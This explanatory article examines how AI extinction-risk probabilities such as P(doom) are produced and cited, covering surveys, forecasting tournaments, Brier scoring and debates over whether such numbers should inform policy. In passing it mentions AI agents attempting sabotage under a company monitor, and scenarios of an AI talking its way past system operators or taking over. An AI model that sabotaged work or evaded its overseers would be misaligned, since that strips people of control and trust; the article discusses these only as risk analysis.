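# Placeholder numbers mistaken for forecasts in AI risk discussion

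## What a placeholder number is and where it comes from

A placeholder number is a stated probability that comes almost entirely from a default and would have been much the same had the evidence been different. People often discuss the risks of artificial intelligence in percentages. Researchers answer surveys about the chance that AI will cause human extinction. Traders bet on AI milestones in prediction markets, where a contract pays out if some event happens and onlookers treat its price as a probability. Analysts build models that turn a list of assumptions into a single figure. Many of these numbers summarise evidence that somebody has weighed, but others are placeholders, set by the price at which a market opened, the options on a questionnaire, or a starting value that a modeller needed and had no good way to choose. "Placeholder number" is a descriptive label, as statisticians and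 forecasters have no established term.

We can apply this definition by asking whether a number would have changed if the evidence had been different. A weather forecaster who announces a 30% chance of rain would have announced 5% if the satellite pictures had shown clear skies, so her number passes the test. A thermometer stuck at 20 degrees fails, even when the room happens to be at 20 degrees. A placeholder can also be accurate by luck, but it still gives readers no reason to change their minds.

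A reader can use probability theory to calculate how informative an expert's number is. Suppose the reader does not know whether the evidence an expert has seen is alarming or reassuring, and puts 50% on each. The expert then gives "10%" as the chance of a catastrophe. If experts with alarming evidence give that answer 40% of the time, and experts with reassuring evidence give it 4% of the time, the answer is ten times likelier in the alarming case, and the reader should move from 50% to 10/11, or about 91%. But if experts often say 10% in both cases because it is a convenient round number, the rates might be 40% and 30%, and the reader should move only to 4/7, or about 57%. If the rates are equal, the answer is a pure placeholder and the reader should stay at 50%. Informativeness is a matter of degree, and most real figures probably fall somewhere between the first case and the last.

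The test is hard to apply directly because nobody can rerun history with different evidence. A workable substitute is to keep the evidence the same and change the default, such as the answer scale or the starting value. If the figure moves a long way, the default accounted for much of it, though the figure may also depend on the evidence.

Placeholders are often harmless, as when a modeller types in a value so that a spreadsheet will calculate. They become a problem when someone cites them as findings. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, imagine two people announcing an 80% probability that aliens will land within ten years. Anyone would ask for evidence, because "probabilities carry no authority by themselves." They add that the probabilities people encounter usually come from some grounded method, so people tend to give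 a guess more credit when it is expressed as a number than when it is expressed in words.

### Three ordinary sources

In a hypothetical example, a user of a forecasting site opens a question on whether an AI system will cause a blackout in a European capital before 2030. The site starts every question at 50%, and nobody trades. Three months later, a newsletter reports that "the markets" put the blackout at even odds. The page would have shown 50% however secure or fragile the power grid was. If a few small trades had lowered the price to 44%, the figure would carry a little information, but it would still mostly reflect the opening price.

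Surveys can also produce placeholder numbers through the answers they offer. Suppose a questionnaire on the chance of an AI catastrophe has five buttons: 1%, 5%, 10%, 25% and 50%. A respondent who thinks a catastrophe is unlikely but worth worrying about clicks the middle one, 10%. If the buttons were 0.01%, 0.1%, 1%, 5% and 10%, the same person with the same opinion might well click 1%. The answer still conveys a rough attitude, since someone who thought catastrophe nearly certain would have chosen the highest option, but the specific number comes from the options offered.

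A prior is the probability that someone assigns before considering the evidence under discussion. For example, an analyst building a model of accidents at AI companies needs a prior for the failure of a certain safeguard. She has no data, so she enters 10% as a placeholder to get the model running. The model multiplies it by two other inputs, 60% and 50%, which she has researched, and gives 3%. If she had entered 1% instead, the result would have been 0.3%. A reader who sees only the 3% can't tell that its size depends on an input with no research behind it.

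### What P(doom) refers to

Many of the most quoted figures in this field are called P(doom), a person's stated probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. The term came from the rationalist community, a loose network of people around the web forum LessWrong who like to put probabilities on their beliefs, and it reached newspapers in 2023. It has no fixed definition. *Stop talking about p(doom)*, by the writer Isaac King (2024), lists some possible meanings: that AI kills everyone within five to ten years, that it does so within 80 to 200 years, that people die soon after someone builds artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly a system as capable as a human across the board), or that they die soon after someone builds superintelligence. King thinks there are about ten more.

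Two figures can differ because they describe different events. A commenter on King's essay imagines two people who both think it very likely that humanity will lose control of its future to AI, and who both doubt that AI will kill everyone. One reports 90% because he counts the loss of control as doom, while the other counts only deaths and reports 5%. They agree about almost everything, but their actual disagreement, over whether building AI is worth the consequences, never comes up.

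The time span varies as much. In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, gave an estimate of above 10% over a decade. According to King, the podcaster Lex Fridman apparently means the chance that AI kills us at any point in the future.

The number also depends on what the speaker takes for granted. Someone may think there is a 50% chance that anybody will build superintelligence this century, a 20% chance of catastrophe if they do, and no chance otherwise. With the same beliefs, this person can report either 20%, the risk conditional on superintelligence, or 0.5 × 0.2 = 10%, the unconditional risk. In a thread reproduced in the LessWrong post *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk, objects that a useful figure would also be conditional on what people do about the danger. The post recommends that speakers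 at least separate the risk of building superintelligence soon, with present techniques, from the overall risk.

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a repeated survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, asked experts in May and June 2026 about an AI-caused catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's people within five years. LEAP's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the median expert's answers under two assumptions about AI progress up to 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant to human workers, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks.

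| AI progress by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The lowest and highest entries differ by a factor of 125, though they come from the same panel in the same weeks and concern the same kind of catastrophe. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 a milder AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage. A journalist could truthfully attribute 0.08%, 10% or 62% to these experts as "the risk from AI". The experts gave higher figures for faster progress and longer horizons, so they were not all repeating one stock figure. But getting that order right is much easier than knowing whether the whole table should be ten times higher or lower.

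Groups of survey respondents sometimes give a narrow event a higher median probability than a broader event that includes it. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023 and put three versions of an extinction question to separate groups of them. The median was 5% for future AI advances causing human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", but 10% when the question specified that the cause would be human inability to control advanced AI. Loss of control is only one way AI advances could lead to extinction, so the narrower event cannot be more probable than the broader one. Each researcher saw only one version, so no individual gave contradictory answers, but the groups came from the same pool of researchers. A third version limited the broad question to the next 100 years. The median was still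 5%, and the mean was 14.4%, compared with 16.2% without the time limit. The unchanged median could mean that most respondents already had the coming century in mind, or that 5% is simply the number people give when they mean "small, but not negligible".

Even nearly identical wording does not guarantee comparable figures. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey at a Harvard event that adapted the broad version of the question. Before the event began, the audience's median answer fell in the 40–60% bin. The midpoint of that bin is ten times the researchers' 5%. The paper suggests as possible explanations a self-selected audience, a small addition to the wording, the use of bins instead of free numbers, and the more than two years of AI progress between the surveys. How much each contributed is unknown.

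The placeholder test is harder to apply when a speaker has not decided which event a number describes, because nobody can then say which evidence should have changed the number.

### Calibration, the Brier score and the constant forecast

Forecasts about many events can be checked once the outcomes are known. One check is for calibration, the match between stated probabilities and frequencies. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 70% chance, about 70% of them happen. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026), which tests AI forecasting systems on past questions, measures calibration by sorting the forecasts into ten bins of equal width and comparing the average forecast in each bin with the share of its questions that resolved Yes.

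The most common overall measure is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. It is the average of (f − x)², where f is the forecast between 0 and 1, and x is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. Suppose a forecaster gives 70% to an event that happens, 20% to one that doesn't, and 90% to another that doesn't. The squared errors are 0.09, 0.04 and 0.81, and their average is about 0.31. The confident mistake at 90% makes this score worse than the 0.25 the forecaster would have got by answering 50% every time.

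Now take a forecaster who gives the same answer f to every question, in a field where a share p of the events happen. The average score is

p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f² = (f − p)² + p(1 − p).

The first term on the right is zero when f equals p, which leaves p(1 − p). *Foresight Arena* (2026), another benchmark for AI forecasters, states the same result for a single event with probability q. The expected score is lowest when the forecast equals q, where it is q(1 − q). Nobody can therefore expect to improve their result by reporting something other than what they believe, which is why forecasters like the Brier score.

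It also means that a constant answer can score well. Suppose 10 out of 100 events happen, and someone answers 10% to all 100 questions without reading them. The ten events that happen contribute 0.81 each and the other ninety contribute 0.01 each, for a total of 9.0 and an average of 0.09. Answering 50% every time would give a much worse average of 0.25. The 10% forecasts are also perfectly calibrated, because exactly 10% of the events happened, but they give no information about which ten would happen.

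Meteorologists have dealt with this for decades under the name climatology, which means forecasting rain every day at its long-run frequency, or base rate. Siegert sets out the standard way of splitting the Brier score, as reliability minus resolution plus uncertainty. Reliability is the gap between forecasts and frequencies, so zero is ideal. Resolution is how much outcomes differed between events that received different forecasts. Uncertainty is p(1 − p), where p is the base rate, so it depends only on the events. A constant forecast at the base rate has zero reliability error and zero resolution, so its whole score is the uncertainty term. Mason (2008) points out that forecasters soon learn that rare events hardly ever happen, put their probabilities near zero, and get a low score with little effort. A score of 0.1 is impressive when half the events occur, but when a tenth of them do,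 it is slightly worse than the constant forecast's 0.09.

Jolliffe and Stephenson, in *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasts Can Never Be Equitable* (2008), call constant forecasts "clearly unskillful" and say the usual remedy is to report a score relative to a reference forecast, such as the base rate. Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, made this comparison for six language models, all since superseded, which saw only the text of questions from the prediction market Polymarket. On questions that resolved after mid-2025, the base-rate forecast, which ignores the content of the questions, scored 0.216 (lower is better). One model had a respectable-looking score of 0.210, which was statistically indistinguishable from the base-rate score. The best model scored 0.183, an improvement of about 15%. The comparison is slightly unfair to the models, because the base rate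 was calculated from the outcomes of those same questions, which no forecaster could know in advance.

The base-rate forecaster knows how often events of this kind happen. The number passes the placeholder test for the class of events as a whole, because a different frequency would have led to a different answer, but it fails the test for any single event in the class. A forecaster with a Brier score of 0.09 on a hundred questions about AI milestones may therefore understand the field deeply, or may have noticed only that about nine in ten such milestones miss their deadline.

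## The case against citing AI risk probabilities

A Brier score compares forecasts with outcomes, so no one could score a forecast of human extinction if it came true. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments should not base decisions on such forecasts.

Narayanan and Kapoor are concerned about governments using extinction forecasts to justify coercion. They accept that a unique event can have a probability, and they don't object to academics or companies forecasting extinction. But a government that limits what people may do must give them a reason, and if the reason is a probability, somebody has to be able to explain where it came from. If a government banned the open release of AI models, the companies and researchers who lost by it could fairly ask why the risk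 was 10% and not 0.1%. Narayanan and Kapoor see only three possible kinds of answer: past frequencies, a theory, or the judgment of a forecaster with a good record.

### No past cases and no theory

Insurers estimate a driver's risk from how often similar drivers have had accidents. The group they count as similar is called the reference class, and somebody always has to choose it. For car accidents, different reasonable choices might move the estimate by 20%, which an insurer can tolerate. The choice is harder for political events. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who has studied forecasting for decades, points out that a Greek exit from the euro could count as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement, or a forced currency conversion.

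To estimate the probability of extinction caused by AI, people have tried using animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these bears on whether anyone will build superintelligence or lose control of it, which is where most of the uncertainty lies. The choice of reference class can also decide the answer, and no calculation can show which choice is right. An analyst who counts how many past technologies wiped out humanity gets zero, while one who looks at the other human species that once shared the planet with ours finds that all of them are gone.

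A good theory can make up for a lack of past cases. Astronomers have never seen an asteroid impact large enough to end civilisation, but they have recorded thousands of small ones and can extrapolate from them to the frequency of large ones. They can use physics and data from nuclear tests to estimate how big an impact would darken the sky long enough to ruin agriculture. Anyone can check these steps. The nearest equivalents for AI are estimates of how much computation a human brain performs and when computers will match it. They rest on much shakier assumptions, and they don't address whether people could control AI.

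The remaining basis for a probability is judgment. In late 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), in which experts and "superforecasters", people with excellent records on other questions, spent months trying to persuade one another. The AI experts' median for extinction by 2100 was 3%, and a quarter of them said 12% or more. The superforecasters' median was 0.38%, and a quarter of them gave figures close to zero. The written reasons included scenarios, such as an AI talking its way past system operators, but no quantitative models of how things go wrong. Few people changed their minds. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that the figures mostly reflect the priors people arrived with, in which case they are close to being placeholders. Disagreement alone would not show this, since two groups can weigh the same evidence differently. The failure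 to converge is stronger evidence, although the participants mainly exchanged arguments, which may move people less than new observations would.

### What a forecaster's record can show

Few people would believe a forecaster with a superb record on elections who announced that aliens would land within a year, because skill at predicting elections may not carry over to predicting alien landings. Narayanan and Kapoor add that errors about very rare events barely affect a forecaster's record, and they support this with a thought experiment.

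Forecaster F always knows the true probability of an event. Forecaster G knows it too, but never goes below 1%. The true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so G errs only on the 1% of events whose probability p is below 0.01. On those, G's expected Brier score is worse by (0.01 − p)². Averaged over all events, the gap is

0.01³ / 3 ≈ 0.0000003.

Chance affects the scores far more than that. The variance of a single score is about 0.1, so the average over N questions has a standard deviation of √(0.1/N), which falls to the size of the gap only when N is around a trillion. With the logarithmic score, which penalizes confident errors more heavily, detecting the gap still takes about a hundred million questions. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that nobody could tell if a forecaster systematically overestimated rare risks.

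The conclusion is too strong, because the figure of a trillion assumes that F and G answer different questions. If they answer the same ones, most of the luck cancels out, and the same assumptions give F a 95% chance of coming out ahead after about 80,000 questions. If every question concerns an event with a probability below 1%, fewer than a thousand are enough. The thought experiment also concerns the difference between 1% and a much smaller probability. A forecaster who gave 10% to each of thirty independent catastrophes, none of which happened, would already look doubtful, since the chance of that result if the forecasts were right is 0.9³⁰, or about 4%. But there is no set of thirty comparable catastrophes to test forecasts against, so the difficulty with rare events is largely the reference-class problem again.

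Since the essay appeared, outcomes have become known for 38 of the XPT's 172 questions. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* finds that accuracy on those questions had almost no correlation with people's estimates of existential risk. In July 2025, AI systems achieved gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a result to which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and domain experts 8.6%. Narayanan and Kapoor had advised anyone who insisted on using risk estimates to prefer the superforecasters'. On AI progress that would have been a mistake, although the two groups were about equally accurate overall. But *A Prediction Tournament Paradox* (2019), a mathematical study of forecasting contests, finds that even 100 questions are too few to reveal differences in long-run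 accuracy. The near-zero correlation across 38 questions therefore doesn't settle whether more accurate forecasters also give more reliable estimates of extinction risk.

Forecasters can be rewarded for predicting each other's answers, which avoids waiting to see what happens. This has worked for questions about Covid-19 policy, but Narayanan and Kapoor expect it to backfire for extinction. Forecasters can now use the published XPT medians to guess what others will say, so later forecasts may stay near those medians. The range of forecasts could then narrow even if no one has learned anything new about the risk.

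### What the numbers do to policy

Narayanan and Kapoor also think the estimates run too high. People who believe AI will transform the world are more likely to go into AI research, and in the AI safety community a high P(doom) can be a sign of commitment. Scoring rules also push estimates up, because someone who thinks the risk is equally likely to be one in a million or 10% should report the average, about 5%, which comes almost entirely from the higher figure. Narayanan and Kapoor leave aside why forecasters might underestimate the risk, because they hold that whoever wants to restrict freedom carries the burden of proof. This principle is reasonable for a democracy, but it isn't evidence about whether 5% is too high.

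Readers then interpret the figures very differently. Lina Khan, who chaired the US Federal Trade Commission at the time, called herself a techno-optimist because her P(doom) was only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that experts turn vague fears into precise-looking numbers, which officials then turn back into vague fears. Officials who do calculate with the numbers may do worse, because the result is determined by the probability, the input with the least support. A 1% chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 80 million expected deaths, enough to justify almost any restriction, while a 0.01% chance amounts to 800,000.

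In 2024 they advised forecasters to explain their methods, and governments to ignore surveys that merely add up researchers' guesses and to choose policies that help even if the risk is negligible. They still saw a use for forecasts of AI milestones and economic effects, which people can check. *AI as Normal Technology*, their later essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, mainly recommends policies that build resilience, the capacity of a society to absorb harm and keep functioning. They think many of these policies will help however AI turns out: research on risks, transparency rules for developers, incident reporting, protection for whistleblowers, and early warning systems. They reject nonproliferation, or limiting who can obtain powerful AI, because they think governments can't enforce it and that it concentrates power.

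In 2026 they applied this to cyberattacks and biological weapons in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They want AI-assisted security testing for schools, hospitals and power grids, and better screening of orders to synthetic biology companies. They concede that restricting access to the most advanced systems might help in the short run, but they want that time used to strengthen defences, because openly available models are only months behind.

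### Autumn 2026

The argument came back in September 2026, after Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% within a decade spread widely. In *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, the software engineer Jake Gold (2026) objected that a percentage from a senior researcher sounds like expertise even though the field has no record of predicting such events. Shendruk (2026) called P(doom) "a hunch with a percent sign" in *Stop trusting the extinction math*. She argues that readers trust the speaker's reputation because there is no method to trust, and that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms AI already causes, such as deepfake scams.

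Two of her claims go further than the evidence. She writes that combining experts' guesses only turns many baseless numbers into one, and quotes the large survey of AI researchers on how badly experts forecast. But *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* adds, a few lines later, that averages of many noisy predictions can still be fairly accurate. In the XPT, taking the median improved accuracy substantially. Averaging removes errors that differ from person to person but keeps those that everyone shares, so it may do little for extinction estimates, though nobody has shown that it does nothing. She also says that experts guess no better than the public. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that educated members of the public did far worse than the typical participant on the resolved XPT questions. Even so, individual forecasters failed to beat a simple rule that nothing would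 change.

Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, asks what the forecasts are for. Some predictions are small talk, and others win attention or build a reputation. Even an accurate one may not help with a decision. He retells the story of a mainframe manufacturer that carefully forecast world demand for computing power but never asked whether that power would sit in mainframes or in laptops and game consoles. Harford is less dismissive of forecasting than Shendruk. He describes a project involving Tetlock in which AI forecasters estimate the chance of AI disasters of many sizes, from a thousand deaths upward. People can observe the smaller disasters and might learn something from them about the larger ones. This would reduce the reference-class problem but not solve it.

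Harford also quotes Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate and pioneer of neural networks, who told the BBC that a P(doom) of 10% was "not unreasonable" but that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate". A month earlier, Hinton had told CNN that estimates like his were a "wild guess" (Scribner 2026, *Enough predictions*). When Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, complained that the figure had no scientific basis, Hinton answered that he was pointing to a serious risk, not predicting anything specific, and that nobody would board a bus with a 10% chance of crashing (Constantin 2026, *‘We’re creating alien beings’*).

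Nobody would board it at 5% or 20% either, so the example works equally well with any number that isn't tiny. But Hinton also said in the BBC interview that it would be silly to put the chance at only 1%, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *“AI教父”辛顿：AI灾难越来越近，10%概率灭掉人类不是危言耸听* (2026). Someone with no idea at all could not say that. His 10% seems to convey little more than a rough lower limit.

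### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks catastrophe is very likely, and Shendruk lists his P(doom) as above 95%, but Yudkowsky wants people to stop exchanging these figures. He gives several reasons in the thread reproduced in *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”*, and two of them would hold even if everyone had excellent judgment.

The more practical one is that a single figure doesn't show how much people's actions would change the risk, which is why he calls for figures conditional on what people do. Suppose Ana thinks the risk is 60% if companies carry on as they are and 5% under a strict treaty, and puts the chance of a treaty at 50%. Her overall figure is 32.5%. Ben thinks the risk is 32.5% with or without a treaty. They report the same P(doom), but Ana should campaign hard for the treaty and Ben has no reason to. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) make the same complaint about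 forecasts for officials in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organisation RAND. Officials can't learn from a bare 20% whether a given action would change it. The report suggests treating forecasts as scenarios to prepare for, much as defence planners prepare for a crisis over Taiwan without first agreeing on its probability.

One can estimate the value of reducing AI risk without knowing its overall probability. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026), the mathematician Timothy Gowers says he is far too uncertain to argue for any position on the risk, but he reasons that if mathematicians could lower it by 0.1%, they would save over eight million lives in expectation. This calculation uses only the change in the probability, though the change may be no easier to estimate than the probability itself.

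Yudkowsky's other main reason is that people with equal numbers can have "wildly different models". One person may say 20% because she expects safety techniques to work but fears a reckless company, while another may say 20% because he doubts the techniques will work for anyone. Yudkowsky adds that most people lack the training to express such a number meaningfully, and that P(doom) has become part of people's identity, like an astrological sign. He would rather ask people what minimum policy they think would prevent extinction.

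Commenters on the thread found problems with that question too. It doesn't specify who would carry out the policy, or how low the risk must fall before extinction counts as prevented. One commenter who works with such estimates finds it most useful to have conditional probabilities, such as the chance of an AI takeover given a particular safety plan. These answer the objection about actions while keeping the numbers, but they don't answer Narayanan and Kapoor's objection, because a conditional probability needs justification as much as any other.

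### Unchecked numbers and unstated judgments

Nobody has checked an estimate of extinction risk against outcomes, but an untested estimate can still be informative. In the earlier example, the expert said "10%" in 40% of alarming cases and 4% of reassuring ones, so hearing "10%" raised a reader's confidence that the case was alarming from 50% to 91%. Suppose the reader sees an even chance that the expert instead says "10%" in 40% of cases whatever the evidence. The probability of hearing "10%" in a reassuring case is then 22%, the average of 4% and 40%, so the reader's confidence should rise only to 0.40/(0.40 + 0.22), or about 65%. Readers should change their minds less when they don't know how good an estimate is, but they should disregard it completely only when they know it is a placeholder. Narayanan and Kapoor could accept this and still hold that a shift in one reader's opinion doesn't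 justify a government restricting people's freedom.

Governments still have to choose a policy, and that choice depends on a judgment about the risk even if nobody states a number. A reader of the 2024 essay noticed that its authors call the risk unknowable but also say that restricting AI development is likely to increase it. The reader also asked why policies should have to be helpful if the risk is negligible, but not if it is high. The authors' 2025 proposals are open to the same question. *AI as Normal Technology* recommends cautiously promoting competition and open releases, while granting that these might make a superintelligent AI harder to control. That advice makes sense only if such an AI is unlikely enough, or far enough away, for the benefits to outweigh the danger. The essay argues at length that it is, but doesn't say how unlikely would be enough. A critic who puts the chance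 at 5% therefore can't tell whether the disagreement is about the size of the risk or about how much risk to accept.

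## The case that rough probabilities are worth stating

If a city council cares only about money, turning down a $10 million flood barrier that would prevent $500 million of damage in a great flood makes sense only if the chance of such a flood is below 2%, since 2% of $500 million is $10 million. Councillors who turn it down have acted as if the probability is low, even if they sincerely say they have no idea what it is. People who defend rough probabilities about AI think governments are in the same position, and would do better to say what they are assuming.

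### Choices as bets

In his 1926 essay *Truth and Probability*, the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey built a theory in which a person's probability for an event is the odds at which they would bet on it. For example, suppose a ticket pays $1 if it rains tomorrow. If Clara would be equally happy to buy or sell the ticket for 30 cents, her probability of rain is 30%. Ramsey observed that anyone who walks to the station is in effect betting that a train will run. The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti independently developed a similar theory.

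De Finetti showed that a person whose prices break the laws of probability will accept a set of bets that is certain to lose her money. Suppose Clara also thinks 80 cents is a fair price for a ticket that pays $1 if tomorrow is dry. Someone can sell her both tickets for $1.10. Exactly one will pay out, so she loses 10 cents whatever the weather. If her prices added up to 90 cents, the other person could buy both tickets from her, and she would again lose 10 cents. Philosophers call a set of bets that guarantees a loss a Dutch book.

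The same reasoning applies to two medians from separate groups in Grace's survey: 5% for extinction or permanent disempowerment caused by AI advances, and 10% for the same outcome through loss of control. Someone who held both views would sell a $1 ticket on the broad event for 5 cents and buy one on the narrow event for 10. She can never recover the 5 cents she loses, because whenever her own ticket pays $1, she owes $1 on the one she sold. A government can make the same mistake without stating any probabilities, by paying heavily for protection against loss of control while refusing cheaper and equally effective protection against every kind of AI catastrophe, but the contradiction is then harder to spot.

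But the argument doesn't help in choosing the numbers. Prices of 30 and 70 cents protect Clara from a Dutch book whether she lives in a desert or a rainforest. Someone who uses a placeholder for extinction risk is equally protected, as long as their other probabilities are consistent with it.

Inferring a probability from a choice is also hard. The council's refusal is consistent with a flood risk of 1% or of one in a million, and even with 5% if the councillors badly need the $10 million for a hospital. Choices about extinction are harder to interpret, because people disagree about how much future generations count. Someone who gives future generations great weight will accept costly precautions at a far lower probability of extinction than someone who gives them none.

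The theory also assumes that Clara will buy and sell at the same price. A more cautious person might buy the rain ticket only below 20 cents and sell it only above 50. She too would be safe from a Dutch book, but her choices would reveal only a range of probabilities.

If someone bet on human extinction and won, nobody would be left to collect. The two sides can get around this by having the doubter pay the believer $100 now and the believer pay back $200 in 2035 if humanity still exists. But the believer may accept because she is short of cash, even if she doubts that extinction is likely.

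There is a precedent for making institutions put figures on disasters with little history. Carpenter (2026), in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, points out that the US government has for years required insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks. He proposes the same exercise for the most severe AI risks.

### What researchers' guesses are good for

Katja Grace, who has led the large survey of AI researchers since 2016, doesn't think their guesses are reliable forecasts. In AI Impacts' *FAQ* about the survey, she gives two reasons for publishing them anyway.

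People have often assumed, or said outright, that nobody who works in AI is worried about extinction, which would reassure the public if it were true. The survey is good evidence that it is false, even if the numbers are inaccurate. That conclusion holds whether the typical researcher would put the risk at 2% or 15% after careful thought, and fails only if people who write 5% mean that the risk is negligible.

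Researchers who had thought little or very little about smarter-than-human machines gave the same 5% median as everyone else. Grace uses this to show that the 5% figure doesn't come from people who took the survey because they were already worried. It also means many respondents gave 5% without having thought much about the question, so the survey is much better evidence of what researchers believe than of how large the risk is.

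Grace's other reason is that policymakers rely on guesses anyway. A government deciding whether to rush or regulate a technology is guessing how large the benefits and harms will be. She would prefer a trustworthy quantitative model, but where none exists, she thinks the guesses of many fairly well-informed people are often better than the unacknowledged guesses of whoever makes the decision.

She also warns against acting on the exact numbers, which she calls rough estimates. She thinks the right response is often "urgent more dedicated analysis" of the issues behind them. This puts her closer to Narayanan and Kapoor than she first appears, because they object to using survey figures to justify restrictions and she mostly wants to use them to justify research. She still disagrees with them about whether a government should pay attention to the survey at all.

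### A shared reference set

Ezra Karger, an economist who directs research at the Forecasting Research Institute, makes another argument in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). He says that congressional hearings and expert workshops assume AI risks are big enough to matter, but people in these debates rarely say how big they think the risks are. If a public document records what experts and accurate forecasters believe, a speaker can say that she is much less worried than they are and explain what she thinks they missed. Both groups may be wrong, but people can still use the figures to find out where they disagree.

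Karger compares this with the Survey of Professional Forecasters, which has asked economists about inflation, growth and unemployment since the 1960s. The comparison is weakened by the lack of any test for extinction forecasts like the official figures that soon show which economists were wrong about inflation. But a repeated survey can still track changes in opinion. If the format of a question makes everybody's answer twice what it should be in every survey, a rise from 4% to 8% still means that people have become more worried.

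Karger admits that researchers don't yet know how to elicit very low probabilities, and his team found that a question's wording can change the answers enormously. He also sees less evidence so far that subjective forecasts of this kind are useful. He says a policymaker finds it hard to rely on a "black box number" from people recruited online, and easier to rely on analysts who explain the mechanisms involved.

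### Calculating with invented numbers

The blogger Scott Alexander has defended rough numbers as an aid to one's own thinking. In a 2013 essay, *If It's Worth Doing, It's Worth Doing With Made-Up Statistics*, he argued that guesses put through a proper calculation are often better than a hunch.

For example, suppose an AI company has a monitor that catches 90% of attempts at sabotage by its AI agents and wrongly flags 5% of harmless sessions. The monitor flags a session, and an engineer at first thinks it has probably caught sabotage. She has no data on how common sabotage is, so she guesses one session in 1,000. At that rate, 100 out of 100,000 sessions would involve sabotage, and the monitor would flag 90 of them along with 4,995 harmless sessions, so the chance that this flag is real is under 2%. If sabotage is ten times as common as she guessed, the chance is still only about 15%, so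 she has learned from an invented number that the flag is probably a false alarm.

She can trust that conclusion because it holds for every frequency she finds plausible. The method is much less helpful to someone who wants a probability of extinction and has to invent every input, because the answer changes with each guess.

### Evidence of skill

All these arguments would be stronger if people who forecast AI had shown that they are good at it. The XPT (June to October 2022) was partly an attempt to find out whether they are. Months earlier, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) had explained in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that an ordinary forecasting tournament suits the subject badly because forecasters wait too long to learn whether they were right and good early indicators are hard to find.

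The XPT's 169 participants worked through four stages, revising their forecasts and written reasons in teams. According to Hadshar, who summarised the AI results with the institute, the organisers offered prizes for good explanations. They scored questions about dates after 2030 with reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting other participants' answers. The superforecasters did better at this than the experts, and within both groups the best scorers gave lower estimates of risk. This may not reflect better judgment about the future, because the superforecasters' advantage came from predicting one another, and they are a fairly small community who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts together.

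The median probability of extinction by 2100, defined as AI reducing the world's population below 5,000, was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters. Only 29 experts answered that question, compared with 88 superforecasters. Across the whole tournament, about 42% of experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, which has long treated AI risk as a priority, compared with 9% of superforecasters. Half the experts dropped out before the end. Commenters on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* raised both the meetup attendance and the dropouts, which make it risky to treat the 3% as the opinion of AI experts in general.

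The two medians differ by a factor of eight, but both groups gave AI the largest share when asked how to divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among the different risks. This is good news for anyone who has to decide while the experts disagree, but it also means that this decision didn't depend much on which number was right.

In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) suspect that four months of argument changed so few minds because people looked for evidence that confirmed their views, especially on questions where nobody would soon prove them wrong. The participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future, and they overestimated how worried others were. This pattern fits the explanation, but it would also appear if these participants expected the danger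 to come from systems nobody had built yet.

### Short-run accuracy

The low odds participants gave to an AI gold medal at the 2025 mathematics olympiad were part of a pattern. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group assigned to the scores AI later achieved on three other tests.

| Test | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
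| MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY (long reading passages) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The experts were closer every time. If the four results were independent, they would favour the experts by about 65 to 1, the product of the four ratios. But they aren't independent, because anyone who underestimated the general pace of AI would have done badly on all of them. The experts were further off than the superforecasters on green technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024 and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Experts may tend to expect fast progress in their own field, and AI may just happen to be a field where it came.

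The experts and superforecasters would still disagree about extinction if the experts were right about the pace of AI. After the tournament, participants gave new estimates assuming that artificial general intelligence arrives by 2070. The superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts' rose from 2% to 6%.

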